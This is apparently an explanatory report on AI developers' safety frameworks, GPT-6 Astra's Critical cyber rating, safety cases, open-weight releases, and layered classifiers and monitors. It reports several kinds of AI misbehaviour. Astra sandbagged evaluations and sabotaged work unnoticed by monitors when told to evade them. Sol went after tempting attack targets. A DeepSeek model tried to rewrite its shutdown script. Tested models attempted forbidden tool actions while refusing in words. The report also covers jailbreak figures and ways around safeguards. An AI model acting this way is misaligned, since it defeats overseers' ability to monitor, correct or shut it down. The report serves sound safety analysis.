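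The framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing it. As far as public sources show, the company had not published the replacement by early December and was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released GPT-6 Astra. The delay matters because the 2025 framework described safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. If a model did become Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security for that level.

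### Why Anthropic gave up its if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in a similar way. From 2023, if a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have a defined set of safeguards in place or stop until it did. In May 2025 it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold.

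Under version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how those capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk the company thinks remains. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress. The policy has since reached version 3.4, and risk reports are still its main component.

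One reason for the change was that the thresholds had not produced clear answers. Models did well enough on quick biology tests that Anthropic couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. Better studies took months, and by then there was a newer model. Anthropic also thought it might not be able to meet the requirements for its highest levels on its own, since protecting a model from the most capable governments would probably take a government's help. It had hoped other companies and lawmakers would adopt similar rules, but the laws had been slow to come.

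The loss of the general promise to stop drew the most criticism. Anthropic now promises to delay in narrower circumstances, which depend partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, welcomed the risk reports but worried that without fixed lines the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. A promise that a company can't realistically keep also gives it a reason to find that its model is just below the threshold. A report that has to explain the whole risk is harder to game in this way.

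The argument about ambiguous tests is a good reason to write risk reports but not to drop the promise, because Anthropic could have published the reports and still promised to stop whenever it couldn't show that the risk was low. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping the promise, and every other developer can make the same argument.

Anthropic can still slow down when it chooses to. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for better safeguards. The delay is costly and counts in the company's favour, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

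### Google DeepMind's alerts and approvals

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind sets an alert below each level so that testing reveals when a model is approaching it. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, but began preparing safeguards.

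Once a model reaches a level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. The company must approve it before general release. The 2025 version extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A High or Critical level | The risk assessment, informed by capability thresholds | An alert, then a Critical Capability Level |
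| Main document | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for the model | A risk report every three to six months | A safety case for the model |
| Standard | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | A case that the remaining risk is acceptable | A safety case that the company finds adequate |
| When it must wait | Before release at High, and during development at Critical, if safeguards fall short | In limited circumstances | Before general release, if the safety case falls short |

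The documents differ most in their timing. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are tied to a model awaiting approval, so a bad result has an obvious consequence. Anthropic's risk report covers the company's models together. This makes it more useful for catching risks that no single release creates, but it may be harder to tell which finding would have stopped a particular model.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

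OpenAI's first Critical model was a difficult test of its procedure. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had Critical cyber capability. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model has Critical capability if it can, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

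The company paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's files. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident at Hugging Face. It then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls but held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary.

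By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had evidence of three kinds, which were not equally strong.

The simplest result was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model writes attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. These flaws had become public only between June and August. On this set, Astra got its own code to run much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used less computation. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

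The third source was work led by experts. Astra chained several previously unknown flaws into a complete attack on a well-protected browser, which could run commands on someone's computer when they opened a web file. Astra also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The expert work is the most convincing of the three. A perfect benchmark score can come from memory, and 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample, but one working attack on a protected browser proves the model can do it at least once. The published examples don't quite establish that it could do the same to "many" important systems, so the decision still required some judgement. Erring towards Critical was sensible, because wrongly finding the model Critical causes some delay, while wrongly finding that it isn't could be disastrous.

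OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, with advanced cyber functions restricted in the ordinary version. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that this version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits (working attacks on a flaw). A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

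The release was restricted and staged. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending their own systems, and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. A defender who can't use the model to confirm that a flaw is real may leave it unfixed, even though an attacker who has found a jailbreak can use the model immediately.

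### What "sufficiently minimised" meant for Astra

OpenAI said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm from Astra. It gave no number for "sufficiently", so readers can only compare the evidence with their own standard.

Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction.

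Blocking 91.5% of attempts isn't close to enough without other safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also needed classifiers, closer checks on high-risk accounts, and limits on access.

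The comparison with Sol can also mislead, because Astra is more capable. A jailbreak that works on Astra gives the attacker a more capable hacking tool. If an attacker could do more than five times as much damage with a jailbroken Astra as with a jailbroken Sol, the risk from failed refusals would have gone up even though Astra refuses far more often. OpenAI didn't say how much more damage a successful attacker could do.

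A published tolerance would have let readers judge whether these figures were good enough. Suppose OpenAI had said that at most 1% of serious attempts to misuse Astra may succeed. Since refusals fail 8.5% of the time, the other safeguards would have to stop at least 88% of the attempts that refusals miss, and red-teamers could test whether they do. The framework already requires something similar, because staff must choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. But OpenAI published the 91.5% without saying what result would have been too low.

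OpenAI also had to show that Astra wouldn't attack anything on its own initiative. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, when an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

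These results are encouraging, but OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high the true failure rate could be. A week after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that finding no failures did not prove Astra reliable in other settings, partly because Astra was aware of being tested.

OpenAI's tests of its monitoring produced the least reassuring evidence. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction and that it generally respected safety limits better than Sol. But the company was relying on monitoring to catch failures of the model's training, and the monitoring was weaker against this more capable model. Low scores on capability tests also become harder to trust if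 a model can hide what it knows, though this hardly matters for Astra's cyber scores because they were so high.

The evidence strongly supports both the finding that Astra was Critical and the decision to restrict its advanced functions. It also shows that Astra's refusals were much better than Sol's, but not that the remaining risk was low enough, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what level of risk the company considered acceptable.

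For the same reason, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI complied with the instruction to halt development. The company could say that the stricter August requirements were the missing standard and that it paused whatever failed to meet them. But its announcements described those requirements only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept Astra from being released.

### Safety cases

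A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have required them from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, not just show that it passed an inspection.

The difference from a checklist is clearest in the hypothetical biology case. The developer chose a release that blocks advanced biology help for most users and strictly vets laboratories. This release adds 0.75 attacks per 10,000 years. The developer's checklist includes separate passing scores for the classifier and the vetting, but no estimate of how many attacks the release would add.

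A safety case would start from the conclusion that the release adds no more than one attack per 10,000 years, then list what must be true for it to hold. Ordinary users must get hardly any help, few attackers must pass the vetting, and nobody must steal the model. Theft was not on the checklist, and better test scores would not have revealed the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the model and all fifty attackers get a copy for that year. This would add another 0.9 attacks per 10,000 years, bringing the total to 1.65, which is over the limit. To stay within it, the developer would have to get the chance of theft below about 0.6% a year.

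Developers could argue that earlier models were safe to release because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. OpenAI could still say this about its own models in April 2025. A Critical model needs a more complicated argument, because it is safe only if its safeguards work. OpenAI's framework contains most of the parts of that argument. It lists possible claims about malicious users and misbehaving models, with the kind of evidence that would support each. The table applies these claims to Astra.

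| Claim | Evidence OpenAI gave in early September | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get dangerous help | 91.5% refusals in jailbreak tests, plus classifiers | How much gets past all the safeguards together |
| OpenAI will catch those who do before they cause severe harm | Detection of misuse and a team on call at all hours | How quickly it catches them, and how many it misses |
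| People with advanced access can be trusted | A small first group of testers | How often the vetting would admit an attacker |
| Astra won't attack anything by itself | No attempts in tests with tempting targets | Whether it behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Monitoring would stop it if it tried | Classifiers that check its reasoning and actions | How much its ability to evade monitors matters in real use |

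The table shows that a 91.5% refusal rate supports only one of the five claims. It also makes shared weaknesses easier to find. For example, two of the claims rely on monitoring, so a flaw in the monitors could affect both. Google DeepMind explicitly requires a safety case. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is close to one because it must connect each route to harm with specific safeguards and state the limits of the evidence.

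A written safety case can still be unsound. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the document was full of errors and that the people who produced it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake, and it has far less experience of its product's failures than the air force had of a plane that had flown for decades. One remedy is to pay somebody to write the case that the release is unsafe, and to make the company answer it.

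A safety case also needs to state when it stops applying. Astra's would hold only for one model with one set of safeguards and one group of users. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when the conditions of use change so significantly that the old one no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.

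### When users run the model themselves

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model, and the developer can no longer rely on later safety layers. It can't see what people ask, block an answer, ban an account or withdraw the model after finding a flaw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came within a few months of the leading American models.

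The table for Astra no longer includes the claims about catching attackers, trusting users and monitoring the model. The only protections left are those the developer built into the model, such as trained refusals and gaps in its knowledge from removing dangerous material from the training data. Refusals are weak protection because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that testers retrain the model this way themselves before any release of weights. OpenAI did so in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and concluded that even a version trained for misuse stayed below the High level.

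The Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes most of its models, released a 12-page policy on this problem on 3 December 2026. A week earlier, Concordia AI, an organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned to assess one of its models, had shown that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more often without the provider's outer safeguards. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it did so in 12% of tests with the safeguards on and in 40% with them off. People who download a model get something closer to the version without safeguards.

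DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing the weights, it will test the model without the safeguards that run on DeepSeek's servers. The tests will cover four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, DeepSeek will compare the model with two groups of existing models and place it in one of three tiers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out the conditions.

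| Tier | Compared with existing models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards, tests without outer safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
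| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The analysis must also find a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after people download the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company won't release the model. Judging each danger separately is sensible, because a model with middling scores overall could still be the best available at writing malware.

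Under the policy, staff must also record how likely and how severe each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much risk the model adds, both by itself and together with others. The last requirement is unusual. If someone acts on what is recorded, it could help address cases where ten developers each add a little risk.

The tiers are based on the argument that publishing a model adds little danger when people can already download a stronger one. But a model's tier can change as other companies release models. Suppose an open-weight model from another developer can write working attacks on a protected browser. A slightly weaker DeepSeek model that would have been L2 a month before is then L1, and the company can publish it under its normal procedure. When closed models improve, a model that was L3 can likewise become L2 without getting any safer. Only the red lines could stay fixed, and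 nobody outside the company can check how far a model is from them. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

DeepSeek sees benefits in openness because researchers can inspect the model, companies can keep their data on their own machines, and defenders can adapt it to protect their systems. An open release of a model like Astra would give defenders the access that OpenAI restricted, but it would also give attackers the same access permanently. A developer should therefore demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model online, where the company can quickly switch it off if the release goes badly.

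## Running safeguards while the model is in use

A developer that offers its model online can add further safeguards and adjust most of them without retraining the model. Each safeguard relies on different information and can catch only problems that show up in that information.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation so far | Declines, or answers in part | Little extra computing, but changing them means retraining |
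| Input classifier | The user's message | Blocks before the model answers | Another program runs on every message |
| Output classifier | The answer | Stops the answer | Another program runs on every answer |
| Internal-activity classifier | Numbers the model computes while it answers | Stops the answer or asks for a second check | Very little computing, but each model needs its own |
| Limits on tools | The action the model is about to take | Blocks it, or asks the user to confirm | Interrupted work, and rules to write for every tool |
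| Stricter treatment of high-risk accounts | The account's history | Refuses a wider range of requests | Innocent users whom the developer misjudges |
| Wider access for vetted users | Evidence of who they are and what they do | Lifts some of the blocks | Vetting staff, delays and a few bad admissions |

OpenAI's image generator uses both input and output checks. A monitor checks all the text and images the user supplies, and OpenAI blocks the request if any of it breaks the rules. The monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The first check avoids wasting computation on a forbidden image, and the second catches a forbidden image that came from an innocent-looking request. Text output is harder to check because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so an output classifier may have to cut the answer off halfway.

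Limits on tools can be as mild as asking the user to review an action before the model continues. OpenAI may do this in ChatGPT or Codex when its monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task. For customers who use the model through their own software, the task stops. A false alarm may therefore only briefly interrupt a ChatGPT or Codex user, but it ends the task for these other customers. OpenAI expects to interrupt some tasks by mistake, including long-running ones.

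A provider can also do more than refuse a request without banning the user. ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find child sexual abuse material, explains the consequences and points the user towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours.

### Reading a model's internal activity

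At each step of an answer, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

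The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses the model's own processing of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

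Training a probe is harder because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful exchange often opens with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most likely harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

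OpenAI has used classifiers of this general kind against cyber abuse since GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The fullest published figures for safeguards of this sort are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are designed to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules on what content is allowed, separate from the document that describes Claude's character. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples it generated from these rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

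Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public contest with rewards for breaking the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

Each classifier in this design saw only half of the exchange, so attackers could sometimes make each half look harmless on its own. Anthropic's next version used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent on only the suspicious exchanges. In the latest version, a probe checks each exchange first. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier reads it too, and the system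 combines the two scores.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
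| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large. Anthropic estimates that the latest system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. The latest system's rate of serious jailbreaks is about a quarter of the first version's, but red-teamers would find this few in the latest system about 15% of the time even if the two were equally easy to beat. Attempts by the same person also tend to resemble each other, which further weakens the comparison.

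How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The first-version system in the table refused 0.073%, so the drop from that baseline is only about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the latest one.

In 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the latest system to answer all eight questions in detail. That is encouraging, but participants in the same contest also found none for the third system, and experts outside the contest later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Sonnet 4.5 is also several generations old, and each newer model needs its own probe.

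A successful jailbreak may still make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one kind of jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker who gets much worse help with chemistry is less dangerous, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that weakens the answers less.

### Why an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms

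Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a flagged conversation has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the developer blocked everything the classifier flagged, it would block about 105 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

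A second check makes the alarms much more reliable. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 harmful and 200 harmless conversations remain, and the chance that a flagged conversation is harmful rises to 30%. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful conversations, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

The second check can be slow and expensive because it has to process only about 10,000 conversations. Anthropic's latest system takes advantage of this by using a probe to escalate about 5.5% of traffic, or 550,000 out of 10 million requests. The whole system refuses about 5,000. Refusing all 550,000 would be unacceptable, but the probe works well for choosing which requests to check again.

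### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off catches more harm but blocks more innocent people, so the best one depends on how bad each mistake is.

The table shows invented results for four cut-offs, using the same 10 million conversations. Its last three columns give the total cost of both kinds of mistake under different assumptions. The £400 cost of a missed scam text is the figure the bank used when it tested its help line.

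| Cut-off | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Miss £400, wrongful block £2 | Miss £400, wrongful block £20 | Miss £1 million, wrongful block £2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 100,000 | £200,400 | £2,000,400 | **£1.2 million** |
| 0.80 | 5 | 10,000 | £22,000 | £202,000 | £5.0 million |
| 0.90 | 15 | 1,000 | **£8,000** | £26,000 | £15.0 million |
| 0.97 | 40 | 100 | £16,200 | **£18,000** | £40.0 million |

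If a wrongful block costs £2, a cut-off of 0.90 is the cheapest. If it costs £20, perhaps because the users are fraud analysts with a deadline, the developer should raise the cut-off to 0.97. If a miss costs £1 million on average, as it might if a small share of misses lead to disaster, the developer should lower the cut-off to 0.60 and accept 100,000 wrongful blocks.

The general rule is to block when the expected cost of letting a conversation continue is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. If *p* is the chance that the conversation is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *B* the cost of a wrongful block, that means blocking when:

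p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (M + B)

If allowing a harmful conversation costs £400 and blocking a harmless one costs £2, the developer should block any conversation with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Few conversations exceed this threshold. Between scores of 0.80 and 0.90, there are 10 harmful conversations and 9,000 harmless ones, so the chance of harm is 0.1% and the developer should allow them. Between 0.90 and 0.97, the chance is 2.7%, and the developer should block them.

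The best cut-off also depends on how common the harm is. Fraud is much more common than one conversation in 100,000. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, every cut-off would miss a hundred times as many of them. At £400 and £2, the best cut-off would then be 0.80, the value the developer in the bank case had set.

Calculating the cut-off is easier than estimating the harms that go into it. For a biological attack, nobody knows *M*, the harm from a missed case, to within a factor of ten, so the developer has to reuse the tolerances and guesses behind its risk threshold. Wrongful blocks and missed misuse also harm different people. Blocked users complain or leave, while most scam victims never learn which model wrote the scam, so a company has a reason to set its cut-off too high and block too little. For harms that make headlines, the pressure is probably to block too much,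 because a wrongly blocked chemist seldom makes the news.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. Suppose a system refuses 5,000 out of 10 million requests, or 0.05%. If biologists send only 10,000 of those requests but receive half of the refusals, the system refuses them a quarter of the time. Developers should therefore measure wrongful refusals separately for the groups most likely to receive them.

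Instead of blocking an exchange, a classifier can respond to a score by adding a cautionary instruction to the model's prompt, as Anthropic's do, or by sending the exchange to a second check. A mistake then disrupts the user much less, so the cut-off for these responses can be lower than for a block.

### Different rules for different accounts

The same score can mean different things for different users. The next table applies the first classifier, which catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.1%, to three groups of users with invented rates of harm.

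| Accounts | Harmful conversations | Chance that a flagged conversation is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| High-risk | 1 in 1,000 | 49% |

Under the 0.5% rule, a flag from the classifier alone would be enough for a developer to block a conversation from an ordinary or high-risk account, but not from a vetted one. The best argument for treating accounts differently is that it reduces both wrongful blocks and misses.

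OpenAI varies Astra's safeguards by account. For accounts it considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and monitoring uses more context to catch abuse spread over several conversations. By contrast, OpenAI gave a few testers early access to Astra's advanced cyber functions.

When a developer wrongly labels an account high-risk, the mistake keeps affecting the user. A single wrongly blocked message is an annoyance, but a security student with a mislabelled account will get refusals every day, probably without knowing why. The label should therefore expire or be open to challenge.

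The 0.5% rule also assumes that a miss does the same damage in every group. A miss does more damage among vetted users, because the developer has given them more dangerous help. If it does ten times as much damage, the blocking threshold falls to 0.05%, and vetted users' flagged conversations are again above it. Vetted accounts still need monitoring, partly because an attacker can steal one.

### What a second and third layer add

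Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if 5% of attempts defeat all three for a shared reason, such as a subject that none of their training examples covered, about fifty times as many get through.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the shared weakness, because each layer misses 10% with or without it. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the combined miss rate at about 5%, and so would cutting each layer's miss rate to 6% by fixing only other weaknesses.

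A developer has to run the same attacks against each layer separately, and count how many both layers miss, to find out whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks will get past both. If 50 do, the second layer stops only half of the attacks that the first one misses, even though it stops 90% of attacks overall.

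Attackers make this worse, because someone who finds an approach from the shared 5% can use it repeatedly and get past all three layers each time. Red-teamers should therefore look for weaknesses that layers share.

Anthropic has some evidence that a probe and a separate classifier fail differently. On jailbreak attempts by red-teamers, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. This supports using different kinds of information in different layers.

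But it doesn't establish independence. The researchers trained the probe on examples from the data they used for the classifiers, with labels from another Claude-based classifier. They also used the same attacks to choose how to weight each pair of scores and to measure success. Those attacks were old, so the attackers weren't trying to beat the probe.

Developers also have to decide what happens when layers disagree. The table assumes three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful attempts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests.

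| Rule | Harmful attempts missed | Harmless conversations blocked, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any layer objects | 0.1% | 297,000 |
| Block if two of the three object | 2.8% | 2,980 |
| Block only if all agree | 27.1% | 10 |

Blocking when any layer flags a problem makes sense for weapons, where a miss is terrible, while blocking only when all layers agree makes sense for mild rudeness. The figure of 10 is too optimistic because false alarms also share causes. For example, a nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal may well set off all three layers.

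When a first check decides what a second check examines, the two follow a "block only if all agree" rule, because the second check never examines what the first lets through. This is why Anthropic's probe escalates so much of its traffic.

Safety layers can share evidence and still be independent. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) presents a series of checks for small models that organisations run on their own computers. The checks decide whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there are documents to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. When the researchers withheld the supporting documents from the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although the check itself was unchanged. Anthropic's first classifiers had a similar problem because neither had access to the whole exchange.

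The order of the checks also matters. In SAFESHIELD's first stage, a request that matches a list of harmless patterns passes even if the other two tests at that stage would have flagged it. The list helps honest users avoid being blocked by mistake, but if it includes a bad pattern, harmful requests that match it bypass both tests and only the later stages can catch them.

### Models that refuse in words and act anyway

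A refusal in the text of an answer offers little protection if the model has already taken the action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and employment, and used jailbreak prompts to ask for off-limits private data. They ran each scenario with three versions of the standing instructions. One was neutral, one added a warning to check that every action was authorised, and one added encouragement to use tools. They collected 17,420 results in February 2026.

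Even with the warning, models tried a forbidden action and then refused in their final answer in 219 runs, so a tester who read only the answers would have passed all of them. These runs made up about 5% of the jailbreak runs with the warning and occurred with all six models. Nearly half were in law, where talk of confidentiality readily led models to refuse in words.

The table gives the share of jailbreak runs in which the model attempted no forbidden action at all.

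| Model | Neutral | With warning | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences of standing instructions made a big difference, which is useful to any deployer. Claude's lead overstates how well it followed the rules, because under neutral instructions it used no tools in 74% of runs and so couldn't break the rules in those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, because for some reason it used tools less when encouraged to use them.

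Cartagena and Teixeira then added runtime rules, enforced by a program outside the model that blocks forbidden actions and removes personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which the answer contained private data fell by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM) percentage points. The share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden action didn't detectably change, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points.

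This second result supports only a narrow conclusion, because the experiment's design left almost no room for the rules to deter attempts. The rules became visible to a model only when they blocked something, and by then the attempt had already counted against it. The experiment does show that a deployer can't rely on silent rules to improve a model's choices. It needs the rules to stop actions and standing instructions to prevent attempts.

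A safety layer is not independent of the next one if it takes risks on the assumption that the next one will catch them. In one run, Claude's reasoning correctly identified a prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to go along. Claude then decided to "let the access controls handle" the question of permission and tried to read four live passwords and keys. The rules blocked it, but nothing would have done so in a company that had left this problem to the model.

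The rules also flagged forbidden actions in 3.8% of legitimate runs, with rates of 14.2% for DeepSeek and zero for Claude. Some of these alarms were useful. In one run, DeepSeek had to check a single logging setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. No one intended harm, but most administrators would want that request blocked.

The rules run on the researchers' own open-source software, so the researchers had an interest in the software looking effective. All six models are now old. The rules also judge one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that are each permitted but harmful together.

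### OpenAI's published error rates for a child-safety classifier

Outsiders can do little of this arithmetic for most classifiers, because the companies that make them don't publish error rates. Child safety was a particularly secretive field until 16 November, when OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a document describing a model's design, tests and limits) for a new image classifier.

Companies find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have identified. This method can't find new images, so OpenAI's classifier estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. OpenAI built it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material. The classifier is free, but only for organisations that pass a check. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with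 Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must be able to review flagged images and report them.

In OpenAI's evaluation on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would have flagged 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as much abuse. Newsroom America also reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding the same amount of abuse with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. The same number of reviewers could check the flagged images in about half the time.

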